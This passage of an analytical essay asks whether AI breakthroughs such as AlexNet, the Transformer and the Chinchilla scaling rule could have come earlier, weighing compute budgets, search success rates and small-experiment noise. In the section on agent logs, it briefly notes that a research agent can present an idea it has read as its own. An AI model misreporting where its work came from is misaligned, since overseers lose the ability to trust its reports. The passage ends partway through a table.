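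Barnett describes several limits that matter even more for claims about the past. He counted only experiments that appeared in papers about successful methods, which leaves out failed and preliminary runs. He also left out the earlier research behind each innovation and later work by others to confirm that it held up in larger models, so his figures are a lower bound on what researchers spent.

The compute figures are not a lower bound on what the innovation required, because the researchers could probably have managed with less than they used. The trend of 2.53 times a year mostly reflects how much compute researchers had available, so it can't be used to work out what inventing the Transformer in 2005 would have taken. Extending it backwards from the Transformer's 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 2017 gives 6 × 10^14 FLOP for 2005, which is about seven seconds on BlueGene/L, but a comparable innovation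 might have needed a very different amount.

### Success rates from AI research agents

Using the formula c/p requires a value for p, but human researchers rarely publish their failures. AI research agents keep better records. These systems change a model's code, run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next.

Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) describes an agent that Karpathy ran for two days on the training code of a small language model. In 700 experiments, it found 20 changes that helped, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. In a similar test, the agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) kept seven improvements from 93 five-minute training runs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 105 state-of-the-art designs from 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of methods that need less computation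 than ordinary attention on long texts. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), agents improved language models through further training. One of their techniques, annealing, helped in 5 of the 119 cases where they used it.

| Search | Trials | Successes | Trials per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's agent | 700 | 20 | 35 |
| *AutoScientists* | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,773 | 105 | 17 |
| *AutoTrainess*, annealing only | 119 | 5 | 24 |

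These rates of 3% to 8% are for small improvements to a recipe that already works, so they are weak evidence of p for a breakthrough. Some of the successes may also be luck, because an agent that tests hundreds of changes on the same text will keep a few that did well by chance. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents combined and transferred known techniques, and proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer had been.

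Prime Intellect tested this more directly during its 10,000-run experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun. In one phase, the agents could pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none beat the baseline. In the other phases, they kept improving by building on records that human contestants had posted.

The success rate also depends on who is searching. Prime Intellect's agents sometimes tried a new optimiser without adjusting the learning rate to suit it, and dropped methods that might have worked. Annealing may be a similar case, because Barnett's list includes a version of it that Meta used for Llama 3, and *AutoTrainess* suggests the agents struggled to choose the right data and settings. The team of agents in *AutoScientists* reached a given score in 34 experiments, while a single agent took 65. The team's first improvement was a change to the order of two operations, which the single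 agent never proposed in 100 attempts, so p for that agent was zero or close to it.

All these searches used later knowledge. Karpathy's agent had internet access. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) started its search for new architectures with about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on related designs. The 16 agents in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) had only 80 attempts, but they started from a strong design published that year. Even an agent without internet access runs on a language model trained on thousands of papers about Transformers.

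Better records could remove part of this problem. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) had to log every hypothesis with its motivation, budget, result and whether it was kept. From an early stage, it also had to cite the source of each idea or declare that the idea was its own extrapolation. With this log, a historian could drop every hypothesis that rests on a paper from after the claimed date and recalculate p from the rest. Later ideas would still enter through the model's memory, since an agent can present something it has read as its own idea.

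### The search for the Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) is a better test, because its search used no language model. A program kept a population of 100 designs for a translation network. It repeatedly picked a good design, changed parts of it at random, trained the result and removed a weak design from the population.

The program tried about 15,000 designs. So and colleagues set hurdles that a design had to pass to continue training, and over 13,000 designs failed at the first. With the hurdles, the search took 979 million training steps instead of 3.6 billion. They then trained the best 20 designs in full, and the winner matched the large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. Patterson and colleagues put the whole search at 2.91 × 10^21 FLOP, about 280 times one training run of the medium-sized winner and about 70 times Barnett's total for the experiments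 in the original Transformer paper. Either that paper left out most of its search, its authors searched far more efficiently than the program did, or both.

However, the program started with the Transformer in its population. According to Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019), this grounds the search in an area already known to be strong. So and colleagues also made sure that the roughly 10^115 possible designs included the exact Transformer.

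They then ran three searches that started from random designs instead of the Transformer, each trying about 6,000 designs. The best designs from these searches had an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5.23, compared with 4.75 for the ordinary Transformer and 4.50 for searches that started from it. So about 18,000 trials, in a space built to contain the Transformer, produced nothing as good. If the trials had been independent, p would very likely be below 1 in 6,000. But each design descended from earlier ones, so it is safer to count this as three failed searches. Unlike these searches, human researchers would have started from the best design of their day and had reasons for their changes.

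Outsiders can badly misjudge c, as the estimates for this search show. Strubell and colleagues estimated that on ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, it would have emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide and cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million. Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who ran the search, put the real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. A factor of 18.7 came from the size of the trials, because Strubell and colleagues assumed that every trial trained the large Transformer, while the search used a smaller one and an eighth of the data per step. The rest came mainly from more efficient chips and a more efficient data centre.

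Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered across the paper. Strubell and colleagues had also given a separate estimate of 32,623 hours for Google's own chips, almost exactly the 32,633 that Patterson and colleagues later reported. The popular press used the much larger GPU estimate and often presented it as the figure for training a single model.

### Models that know nothing of the discovery

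A language model trained only on text from before a discovery would give a cleaner estimate of p. Researchers could ask it for a thousand proposals and count how many resemble the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test for physics, in which a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff would have to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an AI architecture.

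The test would still leak later knowledge. Web pages with an old date often contain later edits. The person who writes the question might ask for a translation network that doesn't read one word at a time, which reveals part of the answer. The most serious leak is in the grading. A judge today can pick out the one proposal in a thousand that resembles the Transformer, while a researcher in 2014 would have had to build and train candidates until one worked. The test could estimate how often a model would propose the idea, but someone would still have to account for the work of testing the other proposals.

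### The cost of a new drug

Economists have argued about the same questions in drug development, where the data are much better. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016) used confidential figures from ten companies on 106 drugs. About 12% of drugs that entered human trials won approval, so trial costs per approved drug were more than eight times the average trial cost per candidate. They estimated a cost of $1.4 billion per approved drug, including laboratory work. They then added about $1.2 billion for the return investors could have earned elsewhere during development, for a total of $2.6 billion.

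Critics objected that outsiders could not check the data, that the sample covered only drugs the companies had developed themselves, and that the total ignored tax relief and publicly funded research. Vinay Prasad and Sham Mailankody (2017) studied ten companies that had each brought one cancer drug to market, and found a median cost of $648 million. That sample has survivorship bias because it leaves out companies that never got a drug approved. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten (2020) used public records for 63 drugs, allowed for failures, and found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion.

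The highest of these estimates is four times the lowest, largely because the researchers chose different samples and boundaries. In drug development, companies test candidates in a fixed series of stages and a regulator decides which ones succeed, so researchers can measure p. AI has no agreed definition of a trial or a success, so an estimate of the search for a breakthrough is likely to be uncertain by much more than a factor of four.

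### Whether counting failures excuses any delay

A historian could make any advance look compute-limited by counting every failure that preceded it. The ranking rule excludes many of those failures, and the compute needed for the rest must still exceed what the machines of the time could do for the advance to count as compute-limited. If LeCun's group had tried 50 other ideas before pixel shifts for the 1989 digit reader, at three days each, the search would have taken five months on one workstation. The pixel shifts therefore look idea-limited even with a generous count of failures.

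When the verdict depends on which failures are counted, it is better to say so than to pick one way of counting. If an advance was affordable counting only the project's own costs, but not counting rivals' failures too, the disagreement is about whether a good team could have guessed the right direction. Evidence from the time may settle that.

A stronger objection is that historical spending, like the development ratios, exaggerates what a team with little computing power would have needed. Barnett expects that researchers short of computing power would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, and might look for different kinds of innovation. A search published two years after the Evolved Transformer supports him. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) described a search that needed about 874 times fewer training steps and cost about $1,250,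 compared with up to $150,000 for the original. The resulting design was slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three runs out of four.

The 2021 search used less compute because it trained one large network containing many possible designs and learned which parts to keep, instead of training each candidate from scratch. In 2019, So and colleagues had considered methods of this kind, but found that they needed too much memory at the model sizes being searched and made it hard to start a search from the Transformer. The 2021 search depended on someone solving the memory problem. A fair estimate for an earlier date can therefore assume a team that used compute sparingly, but only with search methods published by then.

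Using less compute per trial can also make success less likely. So and colleagues tried to save compute by using a fraction of the data and stopping very early, but these trials did not predict well enough which designs would do best in full training. One of Prime Intellect's agents made a similar mistake when it stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, because much of the improvement can appear during that decline. If a team's trials each use a tenth of the compute but are 20 times less likely to reveal a good design, its search will take twice as much compute on average.

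## Check whether a small experiment would have shown the advantage

A team with enough compute to run every trial in its search still has to notice when one succeeds. The fifth step is therefore to check whether an experiment that was feasible at the earlier date would have shown that the idea worked. If the benefit appears only in runs that the machines of the time could not do, the advance was compute-limited, no matter how little compute it took to try the idea.

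A good idea can easily look bad in a small test. The test compares it with an old method that people have tuned for years, before anyone knows good settings for the new one. Two runs of the same model with different random starting values also give slightly different results, so a small real gain can look like luck.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual way to express the advantage of a new method is its compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute the old method needs to reach a certain result, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same result:

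gain = C_old / C_new

For example, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares two systems that translated English into French about equally well. The Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and its rival took 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. The rival was an ensemble (several separately trained models whose predictions are combined), so some of that gain comes from not needing an ensemble.

An advance is scale-independent if its gain is the same at every amount of compute, and scale-dependent if the gain changes. The gain from a scale-dependent advance is a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. If f is 2 at 10^16 FLOP and 200 at 10^22, researchers with small machines would find that the new method halves the compute they need, and might reasonably prefer one of its rivals.

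### Transformers against LSTMs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how the gains from well-known ideas depend on scale. It starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The figures below come from the revised version of the 2025 paper.

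They first ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

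When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the later changes together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. Ablations therefore exaggerate what each idea would have been worth to the people who first had it, because the rest of a modern recipe is adapted to it.

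They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss each architecture reached at each amount of compute.

| Point of comparison | Gain of the Transformer over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4, which takes the Transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 29 |
| Compute typical of 2017 | 77 (extrapolated) |

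Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of 2023, gives a total gain of a factor of 3,360 from all the ideas considered. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, measured on a log scale because the factors multiply. All the other ideas combined account for a factor of only 2.6.

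The share of scale-dependent changes may be higher. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts, in which only a few of a model's many subnetworks process each token, as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains, both growing with compute.

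The paper's most useful result for judging claims about the past is that at 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware over ten years under Moore's law. If a lab limited to 10^16 FLOP per run had known all these ideas earlier, they would have helped far less than the estimate of 22,000 suggests.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains how the larger number can mislead. Suppose researchers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger. Because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, the usual method would show algorithms improving every year, even though nobody had a new idea after 2018. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of such changes.

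The 2023 figures are uncertain because the experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than in the extrapolation. If the difference between the two curves' slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the data at 10^16 FLOP. In all of these cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. The small-scale figures are more certain, but not exact. Comparing individual training runs instead of the fitted curves gives a gain of 5.9 rather than 7.9, and Forethought quotes an earlier version of the paper in which the three gains were 6, 28 and 91.

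### An LSTM with a modern recipe

The LSTM in these experiments uses an architecture available in 2012, but it was trained with methods and data from several later years. It uses AdamW, GPT-2's tokeniser, and web text from a collection published after the Transformer. To set its learning rate, Gundlach and colleagues tested eight values at each of several model sizes and fitted a formula to the best ones.

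They also turned off dropout. A careful 2017 study of LSTMs by Melis and colleagues, which supplied most of the other settings, recommended dropout because language models at the time trained on small data sets. Dropout does harm when web text is abundant. In a test with a small LSTM, turning it off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the fitted curves, replacing the LSTM with a Transformer at 10^15 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.45, so at that scale one setting of the old method mattered more than the new architecture.

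This could bias the comparison either way. An LSTM with the settings people used in 2017 would have done worse on this text, which would have made the Transformer look better. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that unknown "golden" settings could narrow the gap, or even change how it grows with scale.

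Extended downwards, the curves cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would win. That is about a day of computing at 10^8 FLOP/s, the speed of a good workstation in the mid-1990s. The crossing point is only a rough guess, since Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of 10^16 FLOP and more. But it shows how somebody could have built a Transformer on an early machine, compared it fairly with an LSTM, and dropped it for good reasons.

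### The dispute over the XLab study

Researchers disagree about how often large advances look unimpressive in small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. It puts the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in this group. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text.

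Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the study, summarised it for Epoch AI's newsletter in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). He wrote that the largest advances needed "large amounts of compute to develop and validate". If that is right, many claims that a breakthrough could have come earlier would fail at the fifth step.

The XLab team trained two small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each, adding one change at a time.

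| Change | Loss, 50 million parameters | Gain | Loss, 110 million parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1 | 3.542 | 1 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |

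Some of the figures reported for the larger model must be wrong. The XLab team defined the gain by how quickly a changed model reaches the unchanged model's final loss, so a changed model that ends with a lower loss must have a gain of at least 1. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both ended with a lower loss, but their listed gains are below 1.

The combined gain from the advances that XLab calls compute-independent also changed with scale, falling from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. This would mean that these advances help less, rather than more, at larger scale. The table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs, though, so some of the fall could be chance.

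A reply to the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* rejected Josephson's main claim. The commenter pointed out that researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with runs of about 10^19 FLOP, or an hour on one H100. The first signs of success probably came from runs 5 to 100 times smaller. The commenter thought the important question was whether small experiments can identify ideas that work at large scale, even if the gains differ in size. By measuring carefully at several small scales, researchers could in principle predict a large gain even when the small-scale results look neutral or negative.

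The reply also said that XLab had tested only one advance it classed as compute-dependent, multi-query attention, and had measured the wrong thing. The first criticism no longer holds because the revised paper adds sparse attention, but the second still does. Multi-query attention is meant to make text generation faster, not to lower the loss. In 2019 its inventor, Noam Shazeer, measured a fall from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token on an ordinary translation model. The benefit was therefore visible in a small experiment, and the commenter suspects that few people at the time cared about generation speed.

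The reply seems right about the Transformer too. The evidence XLab cites that LSTMs are more efficient at small scales comes from speech recognition. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on text, the Transformer was already well ahead at 10^15 FLOP.

But 10^19 FLOP is small only by recent standards. It would have taken 33 hours on BlueGene/L at 30% of its benchmark speed, and 73 days on one of AlexNet's graphics cards at its theoretical peak. Barnett estimates that all the experiments reported in the Transformer paper together used four times that amount. Josephson makes a similar point about today's labs, where a "small" experiment may use hundreds of H100s. So the reply refutes the claim that these advances needed huge runs, but it doesn't show that a lab could have recognised them in 2005 or even 2012.

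### Knowing which small result to trust

The judgement that a small experiment worked can itself rely on hindsight. We trust the early results for the Transformer because larger models confirmed them. Researchers at the time had many promising results from small experiments and did not know which would hold up at larger scale.

In XLab's experiments on the smaller model, sparse attention had the worst loss of the six setups with at most one change. In the model about twice as large, it had the second-best loss, just behind rotary position encoding. A team that could train only the smaller model, and dropped the setup with the worst loss, would have dropped sparse attention.

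Small experiments can also favor ideas that fail later. Forethought mentions a paper that found that filtering the training text helps at low compute but hurts when there is enough compute. If the finding is right, a historian who searched old papers for early signs of success would find them for filtering as well as for the methods that lasted.

Another commenter on LessWrong noted that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs 1,000 times smaller. This is good evidence that small runs can predict large ones, but OpenAI had already chosen its recipe and was predicting how well it would do at a larger scale. Researchers looking for a new architecture have to make such a prediction for each candidate, usually without a reliable formula.

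More compute makes a better method easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would beat the LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, instead of 1,000 for a well-built one, so researchers would need much less skill or luck to notice the advantage. In an earlier year, when the gap was smaller, a badly built first version could easily have lost to the LSTM.

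### When small runs gave the wrong rule

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. By their formula, a lab with ten times more compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the lab should instead increase both roughly threefold. Their rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained with it.

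Kaplan and colleagues had used the method the LessWrong reply recommends, fitting curves to many smaller runs and extrapolating. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the error to the small size of the models and to two choices in the analysis. One was leaving out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and can be nearly all the parameters in a small model. The other was a warm-up of fixed length, which takes up a larger share of a short run.

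Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules and for the resulting loss, assuming the 2022 results are correct. The table shows what these formulas give at five amounts of compute.

| Compute per run, in FLOP | Model size by the 2020 rule | Model size by the 2022 rule | Gain from the 2022 rule | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million | 29 million | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 10^19 | 270 million | 230 million | 1.0 | Less than 0.005 |
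| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 650 million | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10^23 | 220 billion | 15 billion | 7.3 | 0.11 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend nearly the same model, so an experiment of that size could not have distinguished them. At 10^17 the 2022 rule recommends a clearly larger model than the 2020 rule, whereas at 10^23 it recommends one 15 times smaller. Both rules may be inaccurate at 10^17, but a researcher who tested the 2020 rule only at that size would probably have concluded that models should be bigger.

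*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. The experiments in the 2022 paper used about 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times as much as GPT-2's training run. Today a paragraph is enough to explain the right balance, and anyone who reruns the small experiments already knows which parameters to count and how long the warm-up should be.

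### A test with three numbers

To judge whether a small experiment would have shown an advantage, one needs three numbers. The first is the size of the effect at the scale people could run at the time, which is often much smaller than the effect known today. The second is the noise, meaning how much results differ between identical runs. The third is how many rival ideas showed similar gains at the time, which one can estimate from papers of the same years, including those nobody cites any more.

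Suppose someone claims that researchers could have found the 2022 rule in 2019 with runs of 10^20 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-2's training compute. At that scale, the rule changes the loss by about 0.03. Assume that the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the researchers are also testing 20 other ideas, none of which helps. The standard deviation and the number of other ideas are made up, but a lab can measure the standard deviation by repeating a run.

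If the researchers run each idea once and compare it with one run of the old rule, noise in both runs gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028, which is as large as the effect. A useless idea would then show an improvement at least as large as the 2022 rule's true advantage about 16% of the time, so about three of the 20 would. The 2022 rule itself would show an improvement that large only half the time, and would look worse than the old rule in about one case in six.

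To tell them apart, the researchers could repeat every setup eight times. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of each comparison to 0.01, so the real effect is almost three times the noise. Testing the old rule, the 2022 rule and the 20 rivals this way takes 176 runs and 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 18 times the compute of GPT-2. Alternatively, they could run each setup once at 10^21 FLOP, where the difference is 0.06 and chance would rarely produce a rival as good. That takes 22 runs and about the same total compute, 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

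At the 2019 price of about $50,000 for a GPT-2 run, either plan would have cost around a million dollars. OpenAI could have paid that, so the claim passes for 2019 if the assumed noise and number of rivals are about right. Still, the saving at that scale would have been less than half the compute, and the researchers who did study the question got the wrong answer. The claim fails for 2005 because the 176 runs would have taken more than six years on BlueGene/L, then the fastest computer, at 30% of its benchmark speed.

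## Two worked judgements: AlexNet and the Transformer

AlexNet (2012) and the Transformer (2017) are good test cases for the five steps because both came from small teams that published their training times.

### AlexNet: the claim and the run

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error when the right category was not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports an error rate of 18.2% for a single network. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks and got 15.3%. The best entry from any other team got 26.2%. The often-quoted training time of five to six days on two GTX 580s was for one network, which would have won by eight points. The winning entry took several times more computation.

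A checkable claim is that in 2009 a university group with eight graphics cards could, within a year, have found a single network that beat rival methods by several points on a million labelled photographs.

Running AlexNet on one image takes about 1.43 × 10^9 FLOP, and training on it takes roughly three times that, because the error signal must also pass back through the network. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the full run takes 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Two GTX 580s at their theoretical peak could have done 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in the five and a half days of training, so they ran at about 31% of peak. Nvidia's GTX 285, a leading 2009 card, had a peak of about 0.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At the same 31%, one card would have taken 25 days, and eight cards about three days.

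### AlexNet's parts

Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged.

| Part | An early precursor | First convincing use on a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Fukushima's Neocognitron, 1980 | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 |
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa's master's thesis, 1970 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 |
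| ReLU | Fukushima, 1969 | Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
| Dropout | Averaging many models, 1990s | Hinton's group, July 2012 |
| Training convolutional networks on GPUs | 2006 | Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 |
| ImageNet | Work began in 2007 | Published 2009, contest from 2010 |

The 1970 date for backpropagation comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's history *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Schmidhuber also co-wrote the Cireşan papers, so he has a stake in who gets the credit.

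Two of the six parts, dropout and the ReLU, came too late for the claim. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that without dropout their network overfitted badly, learning the training images too closely and doing worse on new ones. A team in 2009 could have made the largest layers smaller or averaged several networks, and the eight-point lead left room for a worse result. Lacking ReLUs would have hurt more. In a test on small images, a network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with the older tanh units. If the full network had slowed down as much, the three-day run on eight cards would have taken 19 days.

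The images were the other obstacle. Fei-Fei Li arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and got an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, according to *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025). Fellbaum worked on WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and Li used its categories for ImageNet. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* (Understanding AI) reports that one of Li's mentors told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Its writer took a course at Princeton in autumn 2008 and came away thinking neural networks had become a backwater.

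### AlexNet's search

Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. For ImageNet, he trained on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent the next year changing the settings and retraining, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Each run took five and a half days, so if he used only those two cards for that year, the development ratio was at most 66, not far from Kyutai's 40 for its new speech model.

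On eight GTX 285s, 66 runs would have taken about seven months with ReLUs, and about three and a half years with tanh units.

Some failed branches also count toward the project's length. After 2006 many neural network researchers, including Hinton, first trained each layer without labels and then used the labels. An expert group in 2009 would very likely have tried this first. If that branch had used as many runs as Krizhevsky's search, the project would have taken 14 months with ReLUs, slightly more than the claimed year.

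A small experiment could have shown that the simpler method worked. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on GPUs with plain backpropagation, using labels from the start. They got the best published results on three sets of small images, including an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10. The group's next paper, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), cut that rate to 11.21% by averaging several networks. It appeared seven months before the ImageNet contest ended, so the Toronto group wasn't alone in having the main idea. But nobody had yet shown that the advantage would hold on large photographs in 1,000 categories.

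The claim for 2009 is therefore borderline. It passes if the group thinks of ReLUs early and doesn't spend long on training without labels, and otherwise fails. By the end of 2010, ReLUs, the contest images and the GTX 580 were all available, and a group with eight cards could have finished in 2011. AlexNet could probably have come one year earlier, and perhaps two and a half. Over that short period, it was limited mostly by ideas.

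Before 2009 the answer depends on who would have done the work. At 30% of its benchmark speed, BlueGene/L would have needed an hour and a half for one run and just over four days for all 66. Livermore therefore had a computer that could have trained AlexNet in 2005, but nobody had the labelled photographs, so neither "idea-limited" nor "compute-limited" describes the situation well.

### Did the ideas come first?

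*How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, from the research group MIT FutureTech, argues instead that the ideas were ahead of the machines, and that hardware efficiency (how much computing a dollar buys) was the binding constraint for 70 years. Shannon's 1948 work on predicting text introduced entropy, the basis for today's measures of how good such predictions are. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957 and discussed deep networks by 1962. Researchers found early versions of backpropagation several times before it caught on in the 1980s.

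To show this, it estimates the cost of training a modern model with 10^26 FLOP on older computers. ENIAC, which the US Army received in 1946, cost $487,000 to build, ran at about 500 FLOP/s and lasted nine years. The training run would have cost about $9 billion trillion on ENIACs, including electricity and inflation, or 70 million times today's world output. It would have cost about $12 billion on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, and would cost about $105 million on rented chips today.

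The article's arithmetic is mostly right, with one error: it calls the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan 719 trillion-fold, but its own figures give 719 billion-fold. It also contrasts that fall with the 114-fold fall since 2012. Most of the difference comes from comparing 66 years with 14, since the cost fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year in the first period and 1.4 in the second.

The $12 billion would also have been enough only if somebody else had paid for the machines for the rest of their seven-year lives. A single Titan at the assumed 25% of its peak speed would have needed about 470 years for the run, so finishing in one year would have taken 470 Titans at $97 million each, or $46 billion.

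At the same rates, one AlexNet run would have cost $40 trillion on ENIAC and $55 on Titan, so hardware ruled out AlexNet in 1946 but not in 2012. If the cost fell smoothly in between, a run would have cost less than $10,000 from about 2000, but Krizhevsky's 66 runs would have cost less than $10,000 only from about 2010. Pricing a single run would therefore make AlexNet seem affordable ten years too early. Both dates are rough. BlueGene/L's actual price and speed give about $13,000 for a run in 2005, over ten times what the smooth curve gives for that year, and the curve reaches $13,000 about six years earlier.

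AlexNet appeared only two years after this rough date for the search. An advance held back by a lack of cheap hardware should appear soon after the hardware does, so the short gap supports MIT FutureTech's view. So does a 1990 remark it quotes from Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, that slow computers kept networks "relatively small". They wrote before the outcome was known, so their remark is much better evidence than a modern opinion. But it shows only that they wanted larger networks, and researchers in most fields want faster machines.

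The list of early ideas is weaker evidence. Anyone who knows AlexNet's parts can find a precursor for each, as in the middle column of the table. Dropout's precursor there resembles it so little that almost any method from the 1990s could have been listed instead. A researcher in 1965 had no such list and would have met the perceptron as one of many approaches with respected supporters, including hand-written grammars and programs that proved theorems in logic. Most of these approaches contributed little to today's language models, and few people now search old journals for them.

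Suppose researchers in 1965 took 20 approaches about equally seriously, and two of them led to modern AI. The ideas did exist, but a lab would have had to develop most of the 20 to learn which two deserved larger machines. The costs for ENIAC and Titan don't include that work.

Backpropagation gives a more direct test. One of the 1986 demonstrations trained a network of a few units on a simple logic problem, which needs well under 10^7 FLOP. The fastest computers of 1970 could have done that in about a second. Slow machines therefore don't explain why this small demonstration came 16 years later, though they may explain why nobody trained a large network in 1970.

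MIT FutureTech says that later ideas took ingenuity and that some key algorithms were missing. It adds that more computing power would have led researchers to them sooner, by showing which directions were promising. That seems right over decades, but it doesn't settle whether a particular advance could have come three or five years earlier.

### The Transformer: the claim and the ingredients

For the Transformer, the claim to test is that an industrial lab with 100 GTX 580s in 2012 could, within a year, have found the architecture and trained the large translation model of 2017. The GPUs would have cost about $50,000 at the launch price. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes that model, and its reference list helps to date what went into it.

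| Ingredient | Published | Nearest substitute in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| One network that reads a sentence and writes its translation | 2014 | Statistical systems that match phrases |
| Attention | September 2014 | Statistical alignment of words between languages |
| Adam optimiser | December 2014 | AdaGrad (2011), or gradient descent with momentum |
| Byte-pair encoding for translation | 2015 | Word pieces, which Google had used in voice search |
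| Residual connections | December 2015 | Shallower networks |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range | July 2016 | Careful starting values |

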